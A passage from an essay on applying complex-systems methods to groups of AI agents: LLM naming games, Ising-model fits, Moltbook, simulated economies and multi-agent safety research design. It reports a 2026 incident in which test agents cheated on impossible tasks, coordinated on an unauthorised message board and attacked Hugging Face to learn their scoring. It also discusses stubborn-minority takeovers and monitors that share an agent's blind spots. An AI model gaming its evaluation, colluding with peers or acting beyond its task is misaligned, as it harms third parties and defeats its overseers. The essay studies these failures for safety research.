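Citations are also a poor measure of whether an import worked. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that they depend on the field and on social dynamics, and do not fully capture relevance to technology, policy or medical practice. Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper would be far more successful than the work on correlation matrices if citations were the measure. Its citation count is a fair measure of its influence on network science, but gives little evidence of whether protein networks are scale-free.

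### A check on catastrophe theory

The seven conditions were not drawn from the history of catastrophe theory, so that history offers a rough check on them. The French mathematician René Thom developed the theory in the 1960s to describe how gradual changes can have sudden effects. In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, applied it to subjects as varied as aggressive dogs, stock market crashes and war. The theory attracted enormous publicity, followed by a severe backlash.

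Its best-known model, the cusp, has a behaviour x and two controls, a and b. The behaviour settles where a smooth function has a low point, which requires

x³ − bx − a = 0.

If b is negative, x changes smoothly as a changes. If b is 3 and a starts at −3, x rises gradually to −1 as a rises to 2. When a passes 2, that low point disappears and x jumps to 2. Reducing a to just below 2 does not undo the jump, because x stays high until a falls past −2, when it drops suddenly from 1 to −2. So the model describes sudden changes that are hard to reverse, which makes it an attractive way to think about riots or wars.

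Thom proved that, under certain conditions, sudden changes with only a few controls must take one of a small number of basic shapes. The theorem counts two shapes as the same if stretching and bending the axes turns one into the other, so it alone cannot predict when a jump will happen or how large it will be. It also does not identify the controls or show that people's behaviour settles at the low point of a smooth function. In a model of war by Carlos Isnard and Zeeman, the controls were the threat to a nation and the cost of fighting, neither of which has an obvious unit.

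Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used the war model to argue that many such models were seriously flawed. They said the catastrophes did not explain behaviour and only restated that sudden changes exist. Almost any history with a sudden escalation would fit the war model.

The war model met few of the seven conditions. It addressed an old question, but the data were sparse, its key assumption was unsupported, and it gave diplomats no number they could use. The conditions would therefore have predicted its failure. This is an easy test, though, because catastrophe theory is a famous disappointment and the model failed to meet most of the conditions.

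Catastrophe theory works well for caustics but did not work for war. Caustics are the bright curves that form where light rays bunch together, such as the pointed curve on the surface of a cup of tea in sunlight. *Chaos and Complexity Seminar*, a lecture announcement from the University of Wisconsin, explains that the theory suits any subject with a "minimization principle". Optics has one, or something very close to it, because a ray's travel time hardly changes if its path shifts slightly. Physicists can also photograph a caustic and compare it with the predicted shape. In the war model, the assumption of such a principle was not true, and there were no direct data. The mathematics and the publicity were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the theory worked for light and not for war.

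## What have complex-systems methods shown about groups of AI agents?

Groups of AI agents are easier to experiment on than markets or cells. In a typical study, each agent is a copy of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers describe a situation to each agent, record its answer and pass it on to other agents. They can put an agent in the same situation a thousand times, or change one sentence of its instructions and run the group again. This lets them directly check an imported model's assumptions, which physicists could rarely do with traders.

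Some of the results would hold for almost any population whose members copy one another, including very simple computer programs. Others depend on how language models read, remember and choose, and older complex-systems models could not have predicted them.

### Agreeing on a word

Physicists have long used the "naming game" to study how a population can settle on a shared word without a leader. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's memory covers only its last three rounds, and it gets no information about the rest of the population, yet the whole population can end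 up using one word.

People in laboratory experiments also reach agreement this way, as do simulated agents with much simpler rules, so the agreement is weak evidence of anything special about language models. More interestingly, populations in the 2025 experiments developed biases towards particular words even though the individual agents did not have those biases.

A group of agents can abandon an established word if enough of them stubbornly use another one. Researchers call the smallest share needed the critical mass. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 25% in an experiment with people and lies between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. In the 2025 experiments, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model.

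The critical mass also depends on the words, so a population that resists one rival word may give way to another. Flint and colleagues calculated the critical mass for every pair among eight emotion words. In a population of DeepSeek agents, a stubborn minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the population abandoned one word without any stubborn agents, and no number of stubborn agents could bring it back. The words in the classical naming game are interchangeable, so this asymmetry comes from the language models.

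Flint and colleagues also looked for indirect routes. Suppose replacing word A with B takes 40% of the population, but replacing A with C takes 10% and then replacing C with B takes 15%. An attacker could establish B with far fewer agents by establishing C first. Such routes existed for all four models tested, and some led to words that no direct attack could establish.

A null model makes this less alarming. Shuffling the measured thresholds among the word pairs produced more shortcuts than the real data contained. In the real data, fewer than 10% of one-stop routes needed fewer stubborn agents in total than the direct route. These shortcuts mostly ran through a few words, so a defender would have only those few to watch. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the Gini coefficient for how often each word served as a useful stop was 0.64, compared with 0.21 after shuffling.

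### Stubborn agents in well-connected places

In those experiments any agent could meet any other, but Passaro and colleagues let agents meet only their neighbours in a network. To simulate up to 100,000 agents, they replaced each of four language models with a table of the model's probability of choosing each word in every possible memory state.

On a network of 10,000 agents with large hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that the critical mass depends on the stubborn agents' share of all participation in the game. Agents interact along randomly chosen links, so an agent with 55 links takes part in about 13 interactions per round, while one with four or five links takes part in about one. The best-connected 3% of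 agents therefore account for about 16% of all participation, as do a random 16% of agents and the 35% with the fewest links.

The result is useful to anyone protecting a network of agents, but nothing in the calculation is specific to language models. Earlier work on the naming game had also found that stubborn agents are most effective in central positions.

Other results do depend on the model. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won at least 95% of the time if anyone could meet anyone, but "he" always won when each of 100,000 agents had only four neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement under all conditions. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, sparse networks were easier to take over than populations where anyone could meet anyone, but for Llama agents that had settled on the word they preferred, they were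 harder. A safety rule based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in large populations where any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each had four fixed neighbours. The researchers then tested a null model that reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each interaction, which kept the number of links but removed lasting relationships. The agents again failed to agree, which shows that lasting relationships were necessary. Passaro and colleagues report that nobody has observed this effect in human populations.

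Another version of the game shows how much can depend on the wording of one question. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 150 agents its own list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and the listener's language model answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, both agents keep only that word, and if it is no, the listener adds the word unless its list already has it.

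In the classical game, listeners say yes exactly when the word is already on their list. Language models sometimes reject a word that is on the list or accept one that isn't. Let π be the chance that a listener accepts a word on its list, and φ the chance that it accepts one that isn't. When only two words remain, the researchers' mean-field model predicts agreement if

3π − 2φ > 1.

The classical game has π = 1 and φ = 0, so it passes easily. Llama often accepted unfamiliar words at a high "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Microsoft's Phi-3 rarely accepted unfamiliar words, but it often rejected words it already had. At the lowest temperature, its agents collected about 30 words each and still had not agreed when the simulation ended.

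The prompt's wording may account for some of these errors. The prompt asks the listener whether to add the proposed word to its list. If the word is already there, "no" is a sensible answer, but the experiment counts it as an error. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may bias the answers, but did not test other versions.

### How many agents can agree?

Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia studied a simpler choice, in which each agent sees a list of the other agents' opinions and adopts one of two options. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, sets out their rule. The probability of choosing an option is

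P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the option's share of the opinions minus the other option's share, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

Suppose 60% of a group favours one option, so m is 0.2, and everyone updates at once. If β is 2, the majority grows to 69%, then 82%, and settles at about 98%. If β is 0.8, it shrinks to 58%, then 56%, and eventually disappears. The boundary between these two outcomes is β = 1. This update rule is the mean-field version of the Ising model, and the same threshold would apply to magnets or people that followed it.

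De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that β falls as the group grows, so there is a critical group size beyond which agents no longer reach agreement. They reported larger critical sizes for models that did better on a standard test of knowledge. Itkin repeated the measurement with the same prompt and six models. The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile:

| Model | De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia | Itkin |
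|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 50 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not reported | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At least about 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | About 900 |
| DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Not reported | No limit |

The results for GPT-4 Turbo are compatible, but those for the two versions of Llama differ by a factor of about 30. The newer Llama may be better, and Itkin says the new method overestimates β in small groups. The studies support the claim that some models have a limit, but not any particular value for it.

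Itkin's experiments suggest that the limit arises because some models miscount long lists of opinions. This finding is more valuable than the numbers because designers can fix the problem by giving agents the tally. The threshold β = 1 does not depend on group size, so something must make β fall as the list gets longer. The models recognised a 75–25 majority in lists of every length, but some missed narrow majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the exact count of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling and the limit disappeared.

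However, when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to adopt one, β did not fall with group size either. Itkin takes this as evidence that longer prompts are not the cause. But it may also mean that GPT-4o can count a long list when asked to and fails to do so when choosing an opinion. Either way, the cause lies in how the language model handles its prompt, and no one could have found it from the physics of the Ising model.

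### An Ising model with three couplings

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of the Ising model, analysing 9,600 groups of 32 agents. Each group discussed one question for eight rounds, either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. Each agent had its own expertise or personality. It received short messages with reasons from its neighbours, with separate inboxes for friendly and unfriendly neighbours.

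In the basic model, the probability that agent i chooses "yes" is

P = σ(β Σ J_ij s_j + g_i), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here s_j is +1 if neighbour j says yes and −1 if it says no. J_ij is +1 for a friendly neighbour, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for an agent with no link to i. The term g_i is agent i's own leaning on the question. A single number, β, sets the strength of all social influence, so an unfriendly neighbour must repel an agent as strongly as a friendly one attracts it.

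That assumption was false. El and colleagues therefore used one coupling for the effect of any link and added separate couplings for friendly and unfriendly links. For Alibaba's Qwen model on mathematics questions, a friendly neighbour had a total weight of 1.91 and an unfriendly one had a total weight of 0.51. Both weights were positive, so Qwen agents also moved towards the opinions of neighbours labelled unfriendly, but less strongly. The same was true in six of the eight combinations of model and question type. Perhaps good reasons persuade language models regardless of who gives them.

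El and colleagues measured accuracy by giving equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that didn't, and to both answers, so guessing scores 50%. The one-coupling model was close to chance in some settings, with 50.6% for Qwen on mathematics and 53.9% for Llama on politics. The three-coupling model scored 86.3% and 82.4% in the same settings. Across all the language models and both types of question, it scored 75–86% when predicting the next round and 61–77% when predicting a whole run from the opening opinions.

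The study compared these scores with three baselines. One assumes that no agent changes its mind, another ignores social influence, and the third is a mean-field model in which every agent responds to the group's average opinion. The three-coupling model beat all of them in the main tests. Its lead was clear when predicting one round ahead but sometimes small over whole runs. The whole-run lead was about 13 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics but only about one for Google's Gemma, so knowing who talked to whom added little for Gemma.

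The model was also the best method in 11 of 12 comparisons on three kinds of network it had not been fitted to, all tested with GPT-4o-mini. In a test with newer models, El and colleagues formed groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Once fitted to these groups, the equations scored 80–82% on new questions when predicting one round ahead and 67–70% when predicting whole runs. This is a good result, because the equations could easily have worked only for small, older models.

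Discussion usually helped groups find the correct answer to mathematics problems. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. El and colleagues also found that agents with the correct answer had more influence than those with a wrong one. They suggest that this is why groups improve, but their equations leave out the content of the messages, so they can't show whether correct agents are persuasive because they give better arguments.

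The study also reports that, for every language model and both types of question, the fitted equations operate below the groups' average critical temperature, which would explain why opinions harden. The researchers located this temperature by changing the noise in the fitted equations, not in the agents themselves, so the result is still a prediction about the agents.

All of these results concern a single question with two possible answers, in groups where the links between agents never change and each agent sees only its latest messages. But agents that work together on software or research divide up tasks, write long documents and remember earlier work. Reducing their state to +1 or −1 would lose most of what matters. El and colleagues suggest models with more options, and experiments that change a link or a message to see whether the group responds as predicted.

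### Agreement without influence

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) shows that a match with the Ising model can be misleading. The agents are copies of one model, arranged on a square grid. One at a time, an agent learns whether each of its four neighbours says yes or no, then chooses its own answer. Raising the sampling temperature weakens agreement for two of the three models tested, and all three have a temperature at which the group's average opinion fluctuates most. In the Ising model, the peak in fluctuations grows as the width of the grid to the power 1.75.

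The measured exponent for the small model Phi-4-mini was 1.75 ± 0.13, which early econophysics would have counted as a major success. But De Nobili also used the record of every choice to measure how much agents responded to their neighbours, and found almost no influence in this model. The agents agreed because they all preferred the same answer. The exponents for the other two models were 1.02 and 2.01, so there was also no universal law.

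Llama responded most to its neighbours, but its own preference still had a much stronger effect. Under the fitted formula, a Llama agent at the lowest temperature would choose its preferred answer about 94% of the time, even if all four neighbours held the opposite view. Agreement among a hundred such agents provides little more evidence than one agent's answer. This matters for safety because some systems try to catch mistakes by having copies of a model vote, and the copies are likely to make the same mistake.

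El and colleagues found much more social influence, and their baseline without social influence was close to chance for three of the four models. But their agents had different personalities and exchanged reasons, while De Nobili's agents were only asked which state they would like. How much agents influence one another seems to depend heavily on what they are doing, so researchers have to measure it for each system.

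### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents from the site's first eight months. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten.

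It is unclear how much of this activity was the agents' own. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and the site could not check whether an account acted by itself. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The researchers think people could hardly have directed so many interactions by hand. However, some accounts were simple spam programs. Fewer than 1% of posts attracted about half of all the comments collected. These comments were mostly repetitive spam, and the researchers excluded the posts from their analysis.

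The power laws found on Moltbook have the same problems as those found elsewhere. The number of comments per post fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2 in the launch period, but a lognormal distribution fitted better over the full eight months. Either way, a few posts attract enormous discussions and most attract hardly any, as on human sites. Interest in a post also fades at roughly the rate researchers have found on Twitter. Many processes could produce these patterns, so they are weak evidence about how agents think.

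A more informative difference from human behaviour is in how upvotes increase with the length of a discussion. A discussion ten times as long gets roughly ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity, and none accounted for the difference. It may be a real feature of AI agents, or it may result from the instructions people give them.

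Attention on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is very unequal. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, studied 17,417 agents in the site's first week and found that the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions. They also compared the network with rewired versions in which each agent kept the same number of links. The real network was more clearly divided into communities, so the number of links per agent does not alone explain that division. But the share of agents in the largest connected group was about the same as in the rewired networks.

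That second finding matters for claims that Moltbook is fragile. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) linked agents that had commented on each other's posts. When they removed 20% of the agents at random, the largest connected group kept 78% of its original size. When they removed the 20% that had commented on the posts of the most other agents, it kept only 15%. Albert, Jeong and Barabási had found the same pattern in computer networks in 2000. Sodano and colleagues did not compare Moltbook with rewired networks, so they cannot show that its fragility comes from anything except some agents having many more links than others.

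Spam may also exaggerate the effect. One account in the data wrote more than 120,000 comments, about 8% of the total, and the paper does not describe removing spam. It is also unclear what would stop working if the network broke up, a weakness shared by early claims about hubs in cells. Agents find posts through the site's public feeds, so they can read one another without being connected by a chain of comments.

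De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook however slowly it spreads, because the network is scale-free. The danger may be real, but a power law in the network's connections cannot establish it. The theorem behind the warning holds for certain infinitely large networks, and Sodano and colleagues found that Moltbook's network was not strictly scale-free. Neither study tracked whether any misinformation persisted.

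### A simulated economy run by coin flips

Language models can also play the part of people in economic simulations. In EconAgent, each simulated household is a language model that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Its developers reported that the simulated economy follows Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918.

Itkin rebuilt the simulation and replaced the language models with coin flips, so that each household worked with a probability of one half regardless of the state of the economy. The correlation became even stronger, at −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, so fewer workers means less output however households decide whether to work. Reproducing Okun's law is therefore not evidence that the language models behave like people, just as an efficient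 double auction is not evidence that its traders are clever.

EconAgent also produced a Phillips curve, in which wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high. This was a better test because nothing in the program links employment directly to wages, so the pattern has to come from the households' choices. The published correlation was −0.619. Itkin fitted a simple twelve-parameter formula to DeepSeek's decisions and used it to run the households. The correlation depended on how DeepSeek had made those decisions. When it reasoned before answering, the correlation was −0.73 with plain wording about inflation and −0.66 with more dramatic wording. Without reasoning, the correlations were −0.43 and +0.04, respectively. Other versions of the model gave different values, so the correlation reflects the particular model and prompt more than how economies behave.

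This method also lets researchers study very large groups with little computation when all agents react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate. Their average behaviour is then enough to describe the group, and quadrupling the number of agents halves the remaining error. If each community sees different news, the errors do not cancel out however many agents there are. Itkin tested these predictions on 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies, and the main predictions held for 12 sets. Itkin recorded predictions in advance but saved them together with the results, so outsiders cannot confirm which came first.

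The same approach failed for TwinMarket, a simulated stock market in which investors based on GPT-4o reportedly produce fat tails and clusters of turbulent trading. Itkin used simple formulas to imitate the trading decisions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Simulated investors using these formulas followed trends and imitated each other, but their market produced almost no fat tails until Itkin increased how strongly each trade moved the price. These investors were much simpler than TwinMarket's, so they may have left out something important. But the result suggests that fat tails in a simulated market may depend as much on its trading rules as on the language models.

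## How should a researcher choose and test a project on multi-agent AI safety?

Naming games and simulated economies are convenient to study, but people who build and deploy AI agents want to know how groups of agents fail in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The report also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including private information and networks that pass on errors.

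The Cooperative AI Foundation published that report and funds research in the area. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, part of its teaching curriculum, lists research directions that it considers especially pressing. They amount to four questions:

- When do groups of agents become unstable, and how can people monitor and stabilise them?
- When do many agents fail together because they are alike?
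- Which networks of agents are robust, and which are fragile?
- When does a group develop goals or abilities that none of its members has?

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain why the second question is urgent. Developers adapt a few large foundation models for many purposes, so a small defect in one model can cause correlated failures in many places.

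Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers tested AI systems in isolation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found little improvement by August 2026. The only multi-agent tests Anderson knew of in companies' published documents about their new models were some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

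Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call with four other organisations to fund up to $10 million of this research. The agenda, in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, puts realistic test environments first, because progress on the other topics is hard to judge without them. It also includes methods for telling when simulation results will hold in real deployments.

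### A rule of thumb and the Hugging Face incident

The foundation's rule of thumb is that game theory may suit interactions between a few agents with a lot at stake each time, while complex systems theory may suit risks that arise from a very large number of interactions, even if each matters little. An incident in July 2026 is a good test of this rule.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and intended each to work alone. The creators of the tasks estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging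 Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks. METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research for the investigation.

A few agents mattered far more than the rest, which counts against using complex systems theory here, even though the number of interactions favors it. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with it. A mean-field model would leave this coordinator out. Some interactions also had high stakes for the agents. Several agents talked others into experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

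Standard game theory would have been misleading too. Selfish players would use other agents' discoveries and contribute nothing, but METR noticed no such free-riding.

The rule is a reasonable starting point, but the incident involved many interactions and high stakes at once. Choosing the method by the question works better. A researcher needs a model of the population to find out how fast participation grows, but can study why an agent accepts a request that will ruin its own task by repeating an encounter between two agents a thousand times.

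### Contagion or common cause?

On 11 July, soon after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. This looks like contagion. In the simplest contagion model, agents join at a rate that depends on the share, p, that have already joined:

dp/dt = βp(1 − p).

The odds of taking part, p/(1 − p), then grow exponentially. If participation rises from 20% to 90%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 9, a factor of 36. The model therefore fits if β times the time taken is ln 36, or about 3.6.

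But suppose that agents take no notice of how many others have joined, and each simply reacts to the news of the breakthrough at a constant rate λ:

dp/dt = λ(1 − p).

The share of agents that have not joined falls from 80% to 10%, a factor of 8, so this model fits if λ multiplied by the time taken is ln 8, or about 2.1. Each model has one adjustable number, so either can match the start and the end. The models differ in between, because contagion is fastest when half the agents have joined and a reaction to news is fastest at the beginning. That difference is hard to check here because METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions and OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

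A contagion model also predicts that an outbreak will end if its source disappears. According to Anderson, OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July without having noticed the board. New experiments began on 7 July, and within a day some of the new agents were leaving one another messages. About five hours later, a different agent founded the main board without knowing about those messages. Neither the first agents nor the founder of the main board could have got the idea from the erased board.

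Shared training explains this better. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, and OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May. Anderson reports that OpenAI also blames its practice of training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which may have made them too deferential. METR did not investigate the training. The 95% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because METR does not give the experimental model's share of all the agents OpenAI was testing.

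Agents can act alike, and even overload a system, because of a common cause rather than because they persuaded one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 copies of a model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their part of the project exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system all tried to get their own jobs through by asking repeatedly. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

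Researchers cannot tell from the incident how much the board changed agents' willingness to cheat. Agents usually found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so Anderson suggests they may have been unusually easy to influence. METR's records cover only agents that used the board, with no comparison group of similar agents that never found it.

The agents' stated reasons point to both causes. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Most of these agents therefore had a motive of their own once they knew about the opportunity. But one agent recognised that the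 attack was outside its task and still went ahead, noting "task impossible, peers doing it".

Contact with each other made the agents more capable. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. So the board may have had a large effect on the agents' abilities but only a small effect on what they were willing to do.

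Cheating that spreads between agents needs a different remedy from cheating that each agent starts on its own because of its training or an impossible task. Bank failures also need different remedies depending on whether the banks lent to one another or only own the same assets. Cutting off communication between agents would stop cheating from spreading, but copies with the same training could still cheat separately. Removing impossible tasks or changing the training could help even if the agents kept communicating.

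### Turning the historical conditions into choices

Judging by the earlier imports, it seems best to start with a failure that somebody wants to measure. A company that tests agents would like to know how much more often they cheat when they can read one another's messages, because the answer affects how much it should spend on keeping them apart. It is harder to name anyone who needs to know whether a network of agents is scale-free. Some multi-agent failures can be studied without complex systems science. Anderson describes a hacking group that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. People directed that campaign, so a theory of how agents organise themselves would add little.

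The next step is to test the imported assumption on real agents before building a simulation on it. A contagion model, for example, assumes that an agent is more likely to cheat after seeing others cheat. A researcher can test this by showing one agent prepared messages in which others cheat, and repeating the trial a few hundred times. If the messages don't make the agent cheat more often, simulating 100,000 agents under that assumption would waste time.

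The researcher should also write down the null model before running the main experiment. A researcher who chooses it afterwards may be tempted to pick one that the favoured explanation is sure to beat. In a study of contagion, a good null model keeps the AI model, tasks and tools the same but removes contact between agents.

People who build or evaluate agents can prevent mistakes that an outsider would not notice. The first records METR received came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so any estimate from them of how many agents took part would have been far too high. METR raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the records, and OpenAI later supplied a larger set, chosen by whether an agent had used the board. Until its third visit, METR also misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the messages.

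Finally, the researcher should decide in advance which result would end the project. The sealed forecasts of financial bubbles were hard to judge because they had no such rule. Publishing a dated statement of the prediction and the result that would refute it takes almost no effort.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether agents cheat more when they share a message board, and runs the same model on the same kinds of task under three conditions:

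| Condition | What each agent can read | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Only its own task | 15% |
| Replayed board | Messages that other agents wrote in an earlier run | 28% |
| Live board | Messages from 19 other agents, which can reply | 30% |

Agents cheat twice as often on the live board as in isolation, but little of that increase appears to come from interaction. The replayed board is the null model. It keeps the messages but removes the interaction, because nobody can answer the agent or react to what it does. Agents on the replayed board cheat almost as much as those on the live one.

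Of the 30% on the live board, 15 percentage points would have occurred without a board. They reflect whatever the isolated agents have in common, such as their training and tasks. Reading the messages accounts for 13 of the other 15 points, or 87%, and live interaction accounts for only two.

This doesn't rule out contagion, since other agents wrote the replayed messages. It shows that an agent can be influenced without taking part in a conversation, so screening the messages would probably help more than preventing replies. A fourth condition could replace every message about cheating with one of the same length about honest work. If cheating then fell to 15%, the messages about cheating would be the cause. If it stayed near 28%, agents would be reacting to something else about having a board.

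The percentages are also less certain than they look. Suppose the live condition has 200 agents on 10 boards of 20. Agents on the same board read the same messages, so they tend to behave alike. The correlation within boards, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if agents on the same board are no more alike than agents on different boards, and 1 if everyone on a board does the same thing. For n agents on boards of size m, the equivalent number of independent agents is

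n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.2, this is 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42, so the 200 agents provide only about as much information as 42 independent ones.

Overlooking this would give the 30% a standard error of 3.2 percentage points instead of the correct 7.1. If the replayed condition has the same design, the two-point difference between the live and replayed boards has a standard error of about 10 points, so the experiment provides hardly any evidence about the effect of live interaction. Even the 13-point effect of reading is less than two standard errors.

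The researcher needs more boards, because adding agents to the same ten would barely help. Ten boards can never provide more information than 10/0.2, or 50, independent agents, however many agents are on them. With 40 boards of 20 agents in each condition, the 800 agents would provide as much information as about 167 independent ones. The effect of reading would then be about 3.5 standard errors, and the standard error for live interaction would fall to about five points.

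The researcher can now set a stopping rule. Suppose she decides beforehand not to model an effect of live interaction smaller than 10 points. If the larger experiment also finds a difference of two points, an effect much above 10 is unlikely, and she should drop the model of live interaction and study the messages.

The correlation within boards also helps her distinguish shared training from contagion. Shared training affects every board alike, so it raises the overall rate of cheating without making agents on the same board more alike than agents on different boards. Contagion makes cheating much more common on some boards than on others. With ρ at 0.2 and an average of 30%, one board could easily have an underlying rate near 10% and another near 50%. She must assign tasks to boards at random, because otherwise a board with many impossible tasks could look like an outbreak. And if all the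 agents are copies of one model, her results apply only to that model, however many boards she uses.

She also has to make sure that the isolated agents really are isolated. OpenAI thought its agents were.

### Can safety wait for better data?

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators may have to act on incomplete evidence. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which a lockdown does the most good early, when the least is known. The harm from delay can grow exponentially, while the burden of acting early grows only in proportion to time. If a harm doubles every week, waiting three weeks makes it eight times as large, whereas keeping an extra safeguard in place for three weeks is only three times the burden of keeping it for one.

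This is a good argument for precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse. A company doesn't need a fitted model of contagion to check that its test agents can't communicate, or to monitor them with a model from a different family, as Anderson recommends. Useful experiments can also be quick. METR did its work at OpenAI in six days, with about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided.

But the argument for acting quickly depends on how the harm spreads. Kolt and colleagues say that regulators should ask whether a risk is likely to grow swiftly and exponentially. Harm that spreads by contagion can grow this way, and its early stages may give some warning. A fault shared by all copies of a model may have no early stage, because every copy can fail on the same day if they all encounter the same situation. A warning system designed to detect a growing outbreak would miss it. Regulators can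 therefore act before the cause is known, but they should meanwhile fund experiments to identify it, because precautions against the wrong cause could leave the danger in place.

### Will the measurements last?

The second objection is that agents change so quickly that any measurement will soon be out of date. Anthropic's experiments support this. The company gave three agents conflicting instructions about the same program, without telling them about one another. Most groups of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled the conflict. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. OpenAI has deactivated the model most involved in the Hugging Face incident, and even its own researchers can no longer use it, so nobody can now measure how susceptible that model was to its peers.

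A measuring procedure can remain useful after the numbers it produced are out of date. Banks do not expect last year's correlations to hold forever, but they can apply the same cleaning method to new returns. Similarly, a researcher can publish the prompts, the replayed messages and the code so that a company can repeat the experiment on each new model before release. A sudden change in the result would be useful information.

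Relations between measurements may also last longer than the measurements. The order-splitting theory of markets linked two quantities that both vary from stock to stock. For agents, a comparable claim would be that a model's response to a replayed board predicts how much boards will differ when its copies interact live. A researcher could fit that relation on this year's models and test it on next year's. If the relation failed on the new models, the objection would be right about that relation, and the researcher would know within one generation of models.

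### Projects that look promising

The experiment with replayed boards is one suitable project, if a researcher runs it with current models and realistic tools. Another is to measure how often different models make the same mistake. Suppose an agent writes dangerous code in 10% of tasks and a monitor misses 10% of dangerous code. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, dangerous code gets through in 1% of tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and shares all its blind spots, the figure could be close to 10%. Companies already have to choose monitors, so they could use a table of these overlaps immediately. The null model is also simple. It predicts how many errors two models would share by chance, given each model's error rate and the fact that some tasks are harder than others.

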